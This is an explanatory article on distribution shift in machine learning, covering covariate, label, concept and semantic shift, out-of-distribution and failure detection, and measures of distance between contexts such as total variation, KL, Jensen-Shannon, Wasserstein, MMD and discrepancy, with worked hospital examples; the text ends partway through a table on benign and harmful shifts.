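# Measuring the distance between contexts and detecting when a learned generalisation no longer applies

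## What does it mean for a context to be too new for something learned elsewhere?

A machine-learning system learns from examples. Its developers show it many cases together with the right answer for each, adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match, and then put it to work on cases that nobody has answered yet. What the system carries from the old cases to the new ones is a learned generalisation: a rule for turning inputs into answers, usually spread over millions of numbers and written down nowhere. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, note that researchers use the word "generalisation" for the process of building such a rule, for the rule itself and for its application to fresh data. A new context causes trouble in the application. The learning may have gone well, and the rule may fit every training example and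 still fail elsewhere, because many rules fit the same examples and the developers wanted only one of them. (Where a system pursues goals, one form of this is goal misgeneralisation.)

A context here is a kind of situation in which people use the system, described by the cases that occur there and how often each occurs. The training distribution describes the examples the system learned from in the same way. Classical learning theory assumes that the two are the same, with each later case drawn independently from the training distribution. Under that assumption, theorems limit how often a rule is likely to err on new cases. Ilievski and colleagues point out that no guarantee holds in general without it. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases met in use. A case from the training distribution is in-distribution, and a case from some other distribution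 is out-of-distribution, or OOD.

A classifier that has learned from photographs of cats and dogs, and can answer only "cat" or "dog", might be shown a cartoon cat, a badly blurred dog and an aeroplane. None of these looks much like the training photographs. The classifier may well label the cartoon cat and the blurred dog correctly, but neither of its possible answers is right for the aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and point out that the classifier can label the aeroplane with high confidence if it happens to share whatever features separate cats from dogs. How odd a picture looks to a person therefore doesn't determine how confident the classifier is, and neither determines whether its answer is right.

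### How a context can change

If *x* is the input and *y* is the right answer, a context corresponds to a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer. This distribution can be factored as P(x) P(y | x) or as P(y) P(x | y), where the bar means "given". The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons. The chapter also describes a real start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it used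 blood from university students as the healthy samples. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Most of those differences would be absent among the people who would actually take the test.

Covariate shift can cause errors even though the right answer for each input stays the same. A perfect rule would survive the shift, but a learned rule is only an approximation, and the training data constrain it only for the kinds of input they contain. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) makes both points about changes in the patient population: a sound predictor carries over directly, but nothing guarantees its performance on kinds of variation that the training set lacked.

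In label shift, by contrast, the answers become more or less common, so P(y) changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor whose training set contains 0.1% positive cases. In January it starts labelling 5% of patients positive. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but the same finding now makes it more likely that a patient has the disease. Suppose a shadow is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If one patient in a thousand has pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 2% chance of having it; if one in twenty does, the chance is about 51%. A classifier that still uses the old rate will therefore tend to miss cases. Rates can differ even more between real sites. In *Multi-site validation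 of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases from Emory University were malignant, compared with 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD.

Concept shift changes the right answer for the same input. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness change over the years, so a patient with identical symptoms can qualify for a diagnosis in one decade and not in another. Castro and colleagues give an example from imaging, in which hospitals in one project use slightly different grading scales, so the same scan gets different labels. Concept shift sets a hard limit on what any detector can find from inputs alone. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat". Every answer is now wrong, but the pictures haven't changed, so only new labels could reveal the error.

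In semantic shift, a system meets kinds of cases that were absent from its training data, like the aeroplane. A medical example is a disease missing from the training set. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a diagnostic system that cannot detect such cases will make serious misdiagnoses.

In practice, different kinds of shift occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer model developed with a high-resolution research scanner and mostly younger patients, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different range of ages. Both image quality and anatomy change, and the model may even have learned that image quality predicts cancer. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, judged that the methods of the time could not solve cases where the inputs and the right answers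 for them both change.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone worried about a new context may want to know whether the cases as a whole have changed, whether a particular case is unlike the training data, or whether the system is about to be wrong. A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another.

Statisticians test whether the cases as a whole have changed by comparing one batch of cases with another. A batch can change even if no single case looks strange. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) includes a simulated shift in which all the images come from female patients. Each image is ordinary, and only the mixture has changed. A single case can also be very unusual without changing the batch much. For example, one picture of an aeroplane among ten thousand pictures of pets barely affects the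 statistics of the batch.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each case a novelty score and flags those with high scores as unlike the training data. But similarity comes in degrees, which makes it hard to define when a case is OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a standard collection step by step. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4, but there was no natural point at which to say the images had left the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues mention one definition that avoids this ambiguity, under which a set of images counts as OOD once the model's accuracy on it drops below a level the user has fixed in advance. This is probably the most useful meaning of "too new", but it applies only to sets of cases,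 depends on the model, and can't be checked without the right answers.

In practice, people usually need to know whether the system will be wrong on a particular case. Researchers call predicting these errors failure prediction or misclassification detection. Two networks that learn from the same photographs make different mistakes, so one can be right about a picture and the other wrong, even though the picture is equally new relative to their shared training distribution. The cat-and-dog classifier can be right or wrong on both familiar and new pictures.

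| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar case** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" |
| **New case** | A cartoon cat, labelled "cat" | A blurred dog, labelled "cat"; an aeroplane, labelled "dog" |

All four combinations of familiar or new input and right or wrong prediction occur in practice. At brightness factor 2, the network of Guérin and colleagues still classified four out of five images correctly. It also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are as familiar as an input can be. Only semantic shift rules out one of the combinations, a correct prediction on a new input, because the classifier has no label for the new class.

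Guérin and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every new image and accepts every familiar one, and counting how many of a network's errors it would catch. They used 27 collections of new images and two networks. When the new images showed unknown classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and the rest were mistakes on familiar images. On altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. The percentages depend on how many new images the experimenters mixed in. With fewer of them, a larger share of the errors would be on familiar images, and the detector would catch even less.

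Later work reaches similar conclusions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that methods designed to detect novelty consistently predict errors less well than the simplest score available, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, so that the system accepts an answer only if the input seems familiar and the label seems trustworthy. In their tests, the separate novelty score helped a good deal when the new images were very different from the training set, but only marginally when they were close to it.

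### How to score a detector

A detector gives each case a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Two rates describe its performance. Recall is the share it flags of the cases that should be flagged. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share it flags of the acceptable cases. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. An evaluation also has to specify whether the cases that should be flagged are the new ones or the ones the system gets wrong, since the same detector can perform well on one target and badly on the other.

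Plotting recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen new case gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The terminology in the original papers can confuse readers, because in the convention described by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the normal cases count as the "positives", so a "true positive" is a familiar case that the detector correctly let through.

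None of these figures depends on how rare the cases to be caught are, and in use rarity can matter more than anything else. Suppose that 10,000 cases pass through a system and that 100 of them ought to be caught. A detector with 40% recall catches 40 and misses 60. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 99 of the other 9,900. The operator sees 139 alarms, of which 40 are real, or about 29%. In general, if a share π of the cases ought to be caught, recall is *r* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are real is

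rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

If only 10 of the 10,000 cases needed catching, the same detector would raise 4 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Its AUROC could still look excellent, because 40% recall at a 1% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 if the scores of new and familiar cases both follow bell curves of equal width.

People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson raised the problem in 2000 for software that watches for computer intruders. Erbacher (2022) returns to his argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, and complains that computer security still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate must be. One partial remedy is to report precision, the share of alarms that are real, alongside recall. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve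 for settings where OOD cases are rare. That area still depends on the mix of cases in the test, so a test with equal numbers of new and familiar cases will make a detector look better than it will be in use if only one case in a hundred there is new.

### Why the problem has so many names

Several fields came to these questions separately. Economists were writing about samples that misrepresent a population in the 1970s, and Lipton and colleagues found after submitting their paper that epidemiologists' work from 1966 had anticipated their method for estimating label shift. Anomaly detection developed around problems such as fraud, faulty products and network intrusions, where the aim is to find the odd item and there is often no classifier involved. In machine learning, the term "OOD detection" dates only from 2017, according to Yang and colleagues. They count five neighbouring problems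 that developed in isolation: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, outlier detection and OOD detection. These problems differ in small ways. Open set recognition, for instance, also requires the system to classify the familiar cases correctly, while outlier detection has all the data available from the start.

The terms for distribution shift are also inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found it called "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points", among other names. They also found papers that contradicted each other on covariate shift, with one defining it by a change in the relation between input and answer, which the others held fixed. Castro and colleagues have since added the terms "population", "prevalence" and "annotation" shift for medicine, which correspond roughly to covariate, label and concept shift.

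## How can the distance between two contexts be measured?

A distance between contexts is a number that is zero when their distributions are identical and grows as the distributions become more different. Statisticians have proposed dozens of measures, and two sensible ones can rank new contexts differently by their closeness to the training data. Suppose developers trained a system at hospital P, where 50% of patients are young, 30% middle-aged and 20% old, written as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Three other hospitals want to use it. Hospital Q has the same proportions in reverse, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Hospital R treats mostly middle-aged patients, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and hospital S treats no old patients, (0.5, 0.5, 0).

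### Comparing probabilities group by group

Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It runs from 0 to 1, though some authors leave out the factor of ½, so that it runs from 0 to 2. Q and R are both at distance 0.3 from P, because 30% of the patients in one hospital would have to change age group for its age distribution to match the other's. The distance doesn't depend on which group they move to.

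Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Here KL(P‖Q) is about 0.27 and KL(P‖R) about 0.25. The order matters, since KL(R‖P) is only 0.23, and this is why statisticians call it a divergence and not a distance. A single empty group can also dominate the result. Hospital S has no old patients, so KL(P‖S) involves a division by zero and is infinite, even though the total variation distance between the two hospitals is just 0.2. KL(S‖P) is finite, at 0.26, because P treats every kind of patient that S does. This asymmetry can be useful, because if the new context comes first and the training context second, the divergence is infinite exactly when the new context contains a group that training could never have included. For example, a system trained at S would meet old patients for the first time at P.

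Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Dividing this by ln 2 and taking the square root gives a distance between 0 and 1. The distance from P is 0.31 to Q, 0.29 to R and 0.34 to S, so the hospital that was closest by total variation is now the furthest. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) chose this distance for much the same reason in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*. They compare users' requests to a Microsoft application with those in its test set, and they wanted a heavy penalty for any category that is common in one and missing from the other.

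### Taking similarity into account

None of these measures uses the fact that middle age lies between youth and old age. Wasserstein distance does. If probability is a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other:

W(P, Q) = min Σᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ d(i, j),

where tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from group i to group j, d(i, j) is how far apart the groups are, and the minimum runs over every plan that turns P into Q. Let neighbouring age groups be one step apart. Turning P into Q means moving 0.3 of the patients two steps, so the distance is 0.6. Turning P into R means moving the same share one step, for a distance of 0.3.

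Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a set of functions and finds the one whose average value differs most between the two contexts. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, explain that the set has to be rich enough to reveal any difference between the distributions but restricted enough that an estimate from samples settles down quickly. They use sets of functions that come from a kernel, k(x, y), which is a score for how similar two cases are. The maximum then has a simple formula:

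MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where E is an average, x and x′ are independent cases from P, and y and y′ are independent cases from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within each context minus twice the average similarity across them.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions affect MMD. If two patients count as similar only when they belong to the same age group, MMD is 0.42 for both Q and R, which also tie under total variation. If similarity instead decreases gradually with the number of steps between groups, as it does with a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0.39 for Q and 0.27 for R. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one produces extreme values much more often. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

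| Distance from hospital P | Q (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | R (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | S (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| KL(P‖ · ) | 0.27 | 0.25 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Wasserstein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The hospitals have only three groups, with known proportions. Photographs and texts are harder to compare, because two samples of photographs will rarely share an image. Comparing them image by image would therefore find no overlap and give the largest possible distance, even if both samples came from the same source. In *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (2009), Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues show that the obvious sample estimate of total variation does not reliably converge to the true value, and they note that a standard estimate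 of KL divergence can converge arbitrarily slowly. Wasserstein distance and MMD can both be estimated consistently from samples. They also remain informative when two distributions don't overlap. Wasserstein distance, for example, still measures the gap between them, whereas KL divergence is infinite however small the gap is.

Distance is still hard to measure when the data have many dimensions. In *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026) work with radio measurements that form a 32 × 32 grid, or 1,024 numbers per case. Estimating a distribution over that many numbers takes an enormous dataset, so they first project the data into a space with far fewer dimensions, then measure distances there.

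### Training a classifier to tell the contexts apart

A different approach avoids estimating either distribution. Take a sample from each context, label every case with the context it came from, and train a classifier on part of this pile to guess the label. Then measure its error rate, e, on the rest. If the contexts are identical, the classifier can only guess, and e will be close to one half. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, convert the error into a distance,

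2(1 − 2e),

which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 2 when it makes no mistakes. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses the name "proxy A-distance" for it.

If age is the only clue, the best possible classifier predicts P for every young patient, Q for every old one, and picks at random for the middle-aged. It is wrong 35% of the time, so the distance is 0.6, which is twice the total variation. With the best possible classifier, the distance is twice the total variation for any two contexts. Real classifiers do worse, so the measured distance tends to be too small.

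The classifier can also help explain the result. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, suggest examining which cases it classifies most confidently and which features it relies on. This is useful because a large distance can have a trivial cause. If one hospital prints its name in the corner of every scan, a classifier can use the name to separate the hospitals perfectly, giving a distance of 2, even if the patients and scanners are the same.

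### Real differences and large differences

Two samples from the same hospital differ a little by chance, so the measured distance between them is almost never exactly zero. A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the one observed. One general method is to pool the cases, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how large the distance tends to be when there is no real difference. If the observed distance is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the test reports a difference. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes this procedure for MMD. If both samples come from the same distribution, their group labels are interchangeable, so the procedure keeps the chance of a false alarm at the chosen level, here 5%.

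The classifier test doesn't need the shuffling. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that if the contexts are identical, accuracy on n held-out cases approximately follows a bell curve with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). They tried the test on papers from a machine-learning conference, checking whether it could distinguish between topics such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, a small neural network detected the difference in essentially every trial for all five pairs of topics. A fast version of the MMD test detected it in 24% to 97% of trials, depending on the pair.

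A test can also miss a difference between two distributions because it measures a property they share. In another experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution that had the same mean and variance. As they expected, the classical Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test did worst, because it compares average ranks, which were the same in both.

With enough data, though, a good test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose two contexts are so alike that the best classifier gets 51% right, a distance of 0.04 on a scale that runs to 2. To be significant at the 5% level, accuracy has to exceed about 58% with 100 held-out cases, 50.8% with 10,000 and 50.3% with 100,000. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, gives 7%, 64% and practically 100% for these three sample sizes, even though the contexts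 are equally similar each time. Since no two months of real cases come from exactly the same distribution, a busy system that runs such a test every month will eventually raise an alarm every month. A significant result therefore needs to come with an estimate of the size of the difference.

But a raw distance is hard to interpret: is a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.31 a lot? Levit and colleagues try to answer this by using random shuffles in a different way. Privacy rules prevent them from reading users' requests, so a language model sorts each request into categories along 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent or the formality of the language. For each dimension they measure the distance d between real traffic and the test set. They then shuffle the test set's proportions among the categories 50,000 times and take the average distance of the shuffled versions from real traffic. The score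 is

1 − d / (average shuffled distance),

or zero if that is negative. Identical distributions score 1, and a test set no closer to real traffic than a random rearrangement scores 0. Applied to the hospitals, the method gives Q a score of 0, because the average rearrangement of its proportions is 0.19 from P and Q itself is 0.31 away. A hospital with proportions (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) would score 0.38.

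This method shuffles proportions rather than individual cases, so the number of cases doesn't enter into the score, which avoids the problem of huge samples. However, it isn't a significance test, so it can't be used to determine whether a difference is due to chance. The score also depends on what counts as random. Levit and colleagues first compared the real traffic with randomly generated distributions that gave every category some weight. When the real traffic used only a few categories, that baseline made the scores misleadingly low.

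### Counting only the differences that matter to the learner

If the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift), a classifier's error rates in two contexts can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the contexts. This limit is usually far larger than the actual difference. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, observe that such a distance can be large even when a rule carries over well, because it includes differences that don't affect any rule the learner might use.

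Discrepancy leaves those differences out. Let H be the set of rules that the learner can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. For classification, the discrepancy between P and Q is

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|.

The distance is determined by the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two contexts. The definition uses pairs because nobody knows the right answers in the new context. One rule represents the learned rule and the other represents the truth, so their disagreement represents the error.

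Suppose the learner's rules can only treat old patients differently from everyone else. Hospitals P and R both have 20% old patients, so the discrepancy between them is zero, although their total variation distance is 0.3. The discrepancy between P and Q is 0.3. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge that discrepancy is not strictly a distance, because it can be zero for two different distributions. This is an advantage here, because if one of the learner's rules gives the right answers, none of its rules could behave differently at P and R.

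Discrepancy is hard to compute because its definition involves every pair of rules in the set. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) prove a hardness result for the general problem. They then fix the classifier that training produced and compare it only with a limited neighbourhood of rules, which in some cases allows an efficient test of whether to trust that classifier in a new context.

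### A bound on the error in a new context

The best-known use of this idea is a theorem in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the training context the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a rule h in the two contexts, and let d(S, T) be a divergence equal to twice the discrepancy. Then, for every rule h in H,

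ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint rule's error rates in the two contexts, where the best joint rule is the rule in H that makes this sum smallest. The proof of the bound starts from the fact that h can be wrong in the target only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two rules disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree at most ½ d(S, T) more often in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

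Suppose a classifier for a yes-or-no question makes 5% errors in the source, the best joint rule makes 2% in each context, and a second classifier can tell source from target with 20% error. The distance is then 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2. If we use this as the divergence, the bound on the first classifier's target error is 0.05 + 1.2/2 + 0.04 = 0.69. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the classifier will be wrong at most 69% of the time, while tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time. To guarantee an error below 20%, the contexts would have to be so similar that the second classifier could tell them apart no more than about 55% of the time. Even these figures are optimistic, because the classifier test gives only a lower bound on the divergence that the theorem needs. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a valid upper bound is computationally intractable for linear classifiers.

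Nor does the formula above include the cost of estimating the divergence from samples. The full theorem adds

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled cases from each context, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner's rules are. In their experiments on Amazon product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product and linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, this term alone comes to about 9.7, when no error rate can exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.05 would take roughly 400 million reviews of each type. They make clear that they have too little data for meaningful numbers, leave the term out, and use the theory only to see which quantities matter.

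Measuring the term λ requires right answers from the target, and with enough of those, one could measure the error there directly. λ also can't be assumed to be small. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, "cat" and "dog" swap meanings overnight. The divergence is zero, but any rule's error rates before and after the swap add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the bound allows any error rate on the target.

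Mansour and colleagues found that the theorem's bound can be loose even without any shift. If a learner has only one available rule, and that rule is wrong 30% of the time in both contexts, the discrepancy is zero and the target error is 30%. But λ is 30% + 30%, and adding it to the 30% source error gives a bound of 90%. Their own bound, which compares rules with the best available rule in each context, gives the correct 30%.

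### Comparing datasets that have labels

All the distances so far compare inputs alone. When both contexts come with labels, it makes sense to use them, but then the distance needs a way to compare one label with another. How far is "car" in one collection from "dog" in another? Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, represent each label by the distribution of the inputs that carry it. "Dog" becomes a cloud of dog pictures and "car" a cloud of car pictures, and the Wasserstein distance between the two clouds serves as the distance between the labels. The squared distance between two labelled examples is then

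d(x, x′)² + W₂²(α_y, α_y′),

where α_y is the cloud for label y and W₂ is the version of Wasserstein distance that uses squared costs. A second round of optimal transport, with this as the cost of moving one example onto another, gives the distance between the datasets. It needs no trained model, and it works even if the two sets of labels have nothing in common.

The exact nested calculation can take time proportional to n⁵ log n for datasets of n examples. To speed this up, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi approximate each cloud by a Gaussian distribution, because the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians has a formula in terms of their means and covariances. The approximation never overestimates the exact distance. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the calculation further with sliced transport, which projects the data onto many lines and solves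 a much easier transport problem on each line.

Labels help detect when the same inputs are grouped differently in the two datasets, but not when "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The method represents each label only by its inputs, so the old "cat" and the new "dog" have the same representation, and the distance between the two datasets is zero. Representing labels this way lets the method compare unrelated sets of labels, but it also prevents the method from detecting a change in what the labels are called.

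### Why no distance is neutral

Each of these numbers depends on how we choose to describe the cases, so none of them is simply the distance between two contexts. If the hospitals record only age, two hospitals with the same mix of ages are at distance zero even if their scanners are completely different. Leaving out features can never increase the total variation or the KL divergence, and it can reduce either to zero. Wasserstein distance and MMD also depend on how the features are scaled. With equal steps between age groups, hospital S is 0.2 from P and hospital R is 0.3 from P, so S is closer. If a doctor decides that the step from middle age to old age matters three times as much as the step from youth to middle age, the distance from S to P rises to 0.6 while the distance from R to P stays at 0.3.

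An experiment in the earlier paper by Ben-David and colleagues shows how large the effect can be on real data. They used the classifier test to compare *Wall Street Journal* articles with biomedical abstracts, describing both collections in three ways. They also trained a program on the newspaper text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and measured its errors on the biomedical text.

| Description of the text | Distance | Error rate on biomedical text |
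|---|---|---|
| About 3 million original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 dimensions chosen to match the two collections | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The first distance is close to the maximum of 2 and corresponds to a classifier that tells the collections apart about 95% of the time. With either of the other descriptions, a classifier would be right only about 55% of the time, even though the texts are the same. A short distance doesn't guarantee good performance, however. The random projection made newspapers and biomedicine harder to tell apart, but it did the same to nouns and verbs, so the program performed worst with it. The third description relates each feature to others that are common in both collections, which removed much of the difference in subject matter and kept the information the task needed.

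Discrepancy partly avoids this objection because it removes one arbitrary choice: the learner's own rules determine which differences count. But those rules operate on a particular description of the inputs, so two learners can be at different distances from the same new context. That seems right if the aim is to judge a particular system, and it means that the distance describes the system as well as the contexts. Levit and colleagues make their choice explicit by having experts assign a weight to each of the 21 dimensions, so that a change in what users want counts for more than a change in how formally they write.

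Psychology has approached the problem from the other end. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed what he called a universal law of generalisation. A person or animal that has learned a response to one stimulus will give it to another with a probability that falls off exponentially with the distance between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd),

where k sets how quickly it falls. The distance here isn't physical. Red and violet light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people find them more alike than their wavelengths suggest, and two notes an octave apart sound more alike than two notes slightly closer together. No smooth decline appears if the distance is measured in wavelength or frequency. Shepard instead inferred a psychological space from the subjects' behaviour. He started from how often they confused each pair of stimuli or carried a response over from one to the other, and placed the stimuli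 so that pairs with more generalisation between them lay closer together.

In machine learning, researchers usually choose the distance first and then check whether performance declines with it. Shepard's method guarantees a decline because it arranges stimuli in a space so that generalisation between them falls with distance. It doesn't guarantee that a space with only a few dimensions will fit the data, or that the decline will be exponential, but Shepard found both for colours, shapes and sounds, in people and in other animals. He proposed that a learner assumes the stimulus belongs to some region of the space whose members all have the same consequence, without knowing how large the region is. Stimuli closer to the original are more likely to fall inside the region, and averaging over its possible sizes gives a nearly exponential curve.

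A similar space could be inferred for a machine-learning system from how it generalises from one case to another. Distances in it would reflect which cases the system treats as similar, rather than which ones an outsider would. But building the space would require observing the system on the new cases first, which limits its use as a warning. It would also show only how far the system extends what it has learned, not whether the extension is correct, just as a pigeon's pecking at a slightly different colour shows that it has generalised but not whether the new colour brings food.

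## Does a greater distance mean worse performance?

Greater distance often means worse performance, and in some fields the relationship is close enough to predict how well a system will do on unlabelled data. But a distance can reflect any difference between two contexts, including differences that don't affect the system's mistakes. A system can therefore do better in a distant context than in the one it learned from, and it can fail in a context whose inputs haven't changed.

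### Where performance falls with distance

Some of the clearest evidence comes from immunology, where models predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a given target, so that laboratories know which candidates to test. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied ten such models. Five predict whether T-cell receptors bind to particular protein fragments, called epitopes, and five predict whether antibodies bind to variants of SARS-CoV-2 and influenza. Each case consists of several chains of amino acids. The researchers measured how far each chain is from the training sequences, for example by counting the amino acids that would have to change, and then combined these measurements into a single distance.

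Performance fell with distance for all ten models. The correlation between distance and average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, was between −0.81 and −0.92 for the T-cell models and between −0.80 and −0.88 for the antibody models. AUROC correlated much more weakly with distance in the antibody models, with absolute average correlations of 0.28 to 0.58. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to AUROC hardly varying between tests, which left little variation for distance to explain.

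The result also depended on how distance was measured. With the simple average edit distance on one chain, the average correlation for the T-cell models fell in magnitude from 0.87 to 0.43. An earlier benchmark of 50 models had used average edit distance and found a correlation below 0.1. Researchers may therefore find no correlation only because they chose a poor distance measure.

The decline was roughly exponential, like Shepard's curve for people and animals, although here the distance is calculated from the sequences rather than from the models' behaviour. Zheng and colleagues fit an exponential curve to labelled data and use it, with some corrections, to predict performance on a new dataset from its distances from the training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.036 for independent T-cell test sets and 0.070 for antibody test sets. The correlation between predicted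 and true antibody scores was only 0.41, but there were just three antibody test sets, with similar scores. Predictions for individual epitopes were less accurate, with an average error of 0.088. Any method can easily predict performance very far from the training data, because the models do little better than chance there.

The work by Morais and colleagues on radio measurements, described earlier, provides a second example. They judge a distance by whether a model trained on one dataset works well on another that is close to it. They trained neural networks to compress radio measurements, tested each on the other datasets, and found that their best distances had a correlation above 0.85 with performance. For a second task, choosing the direction of a radio beam, they built a distance that also uses the labels and penalises imbalanced datasets. Because they compared many distances by this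 same correlation, the best figure may be somewhat inflated, and a new collection of datasets would be a harder test.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some connection. If the right answer for each input stays the same, then a fixed model's average loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are, satisfies

|loss in new context − loss in old context| ≤ L × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the inputs and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this inequality to work out why performance changes when a company replaces one model with another. Computing L exactly is intractable, so they measure how steeply the loss changes around many held-out cases and take a high value, such as the 99th percentile. A model with a small L can travel a long way without much harm. The inequality also limits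 only the size of the change, so the loss may just as well go down.

### Benign and harmful shifts

A distribution shift is harmful if it makes the system perform worse and benign if it doesn't. This has little to do with distance, as the hospitals from the previous section show. Suppose a classifier from hospital P is wrong for 2% of young patients, 2% of middle-aged patients and 20% of old patients, and that these rates are the same everywhere.

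| Hospital | Young, middle-aged, old | Total variation from P | KL(P‖ · ) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5.6% |
| Q | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 11.0% |
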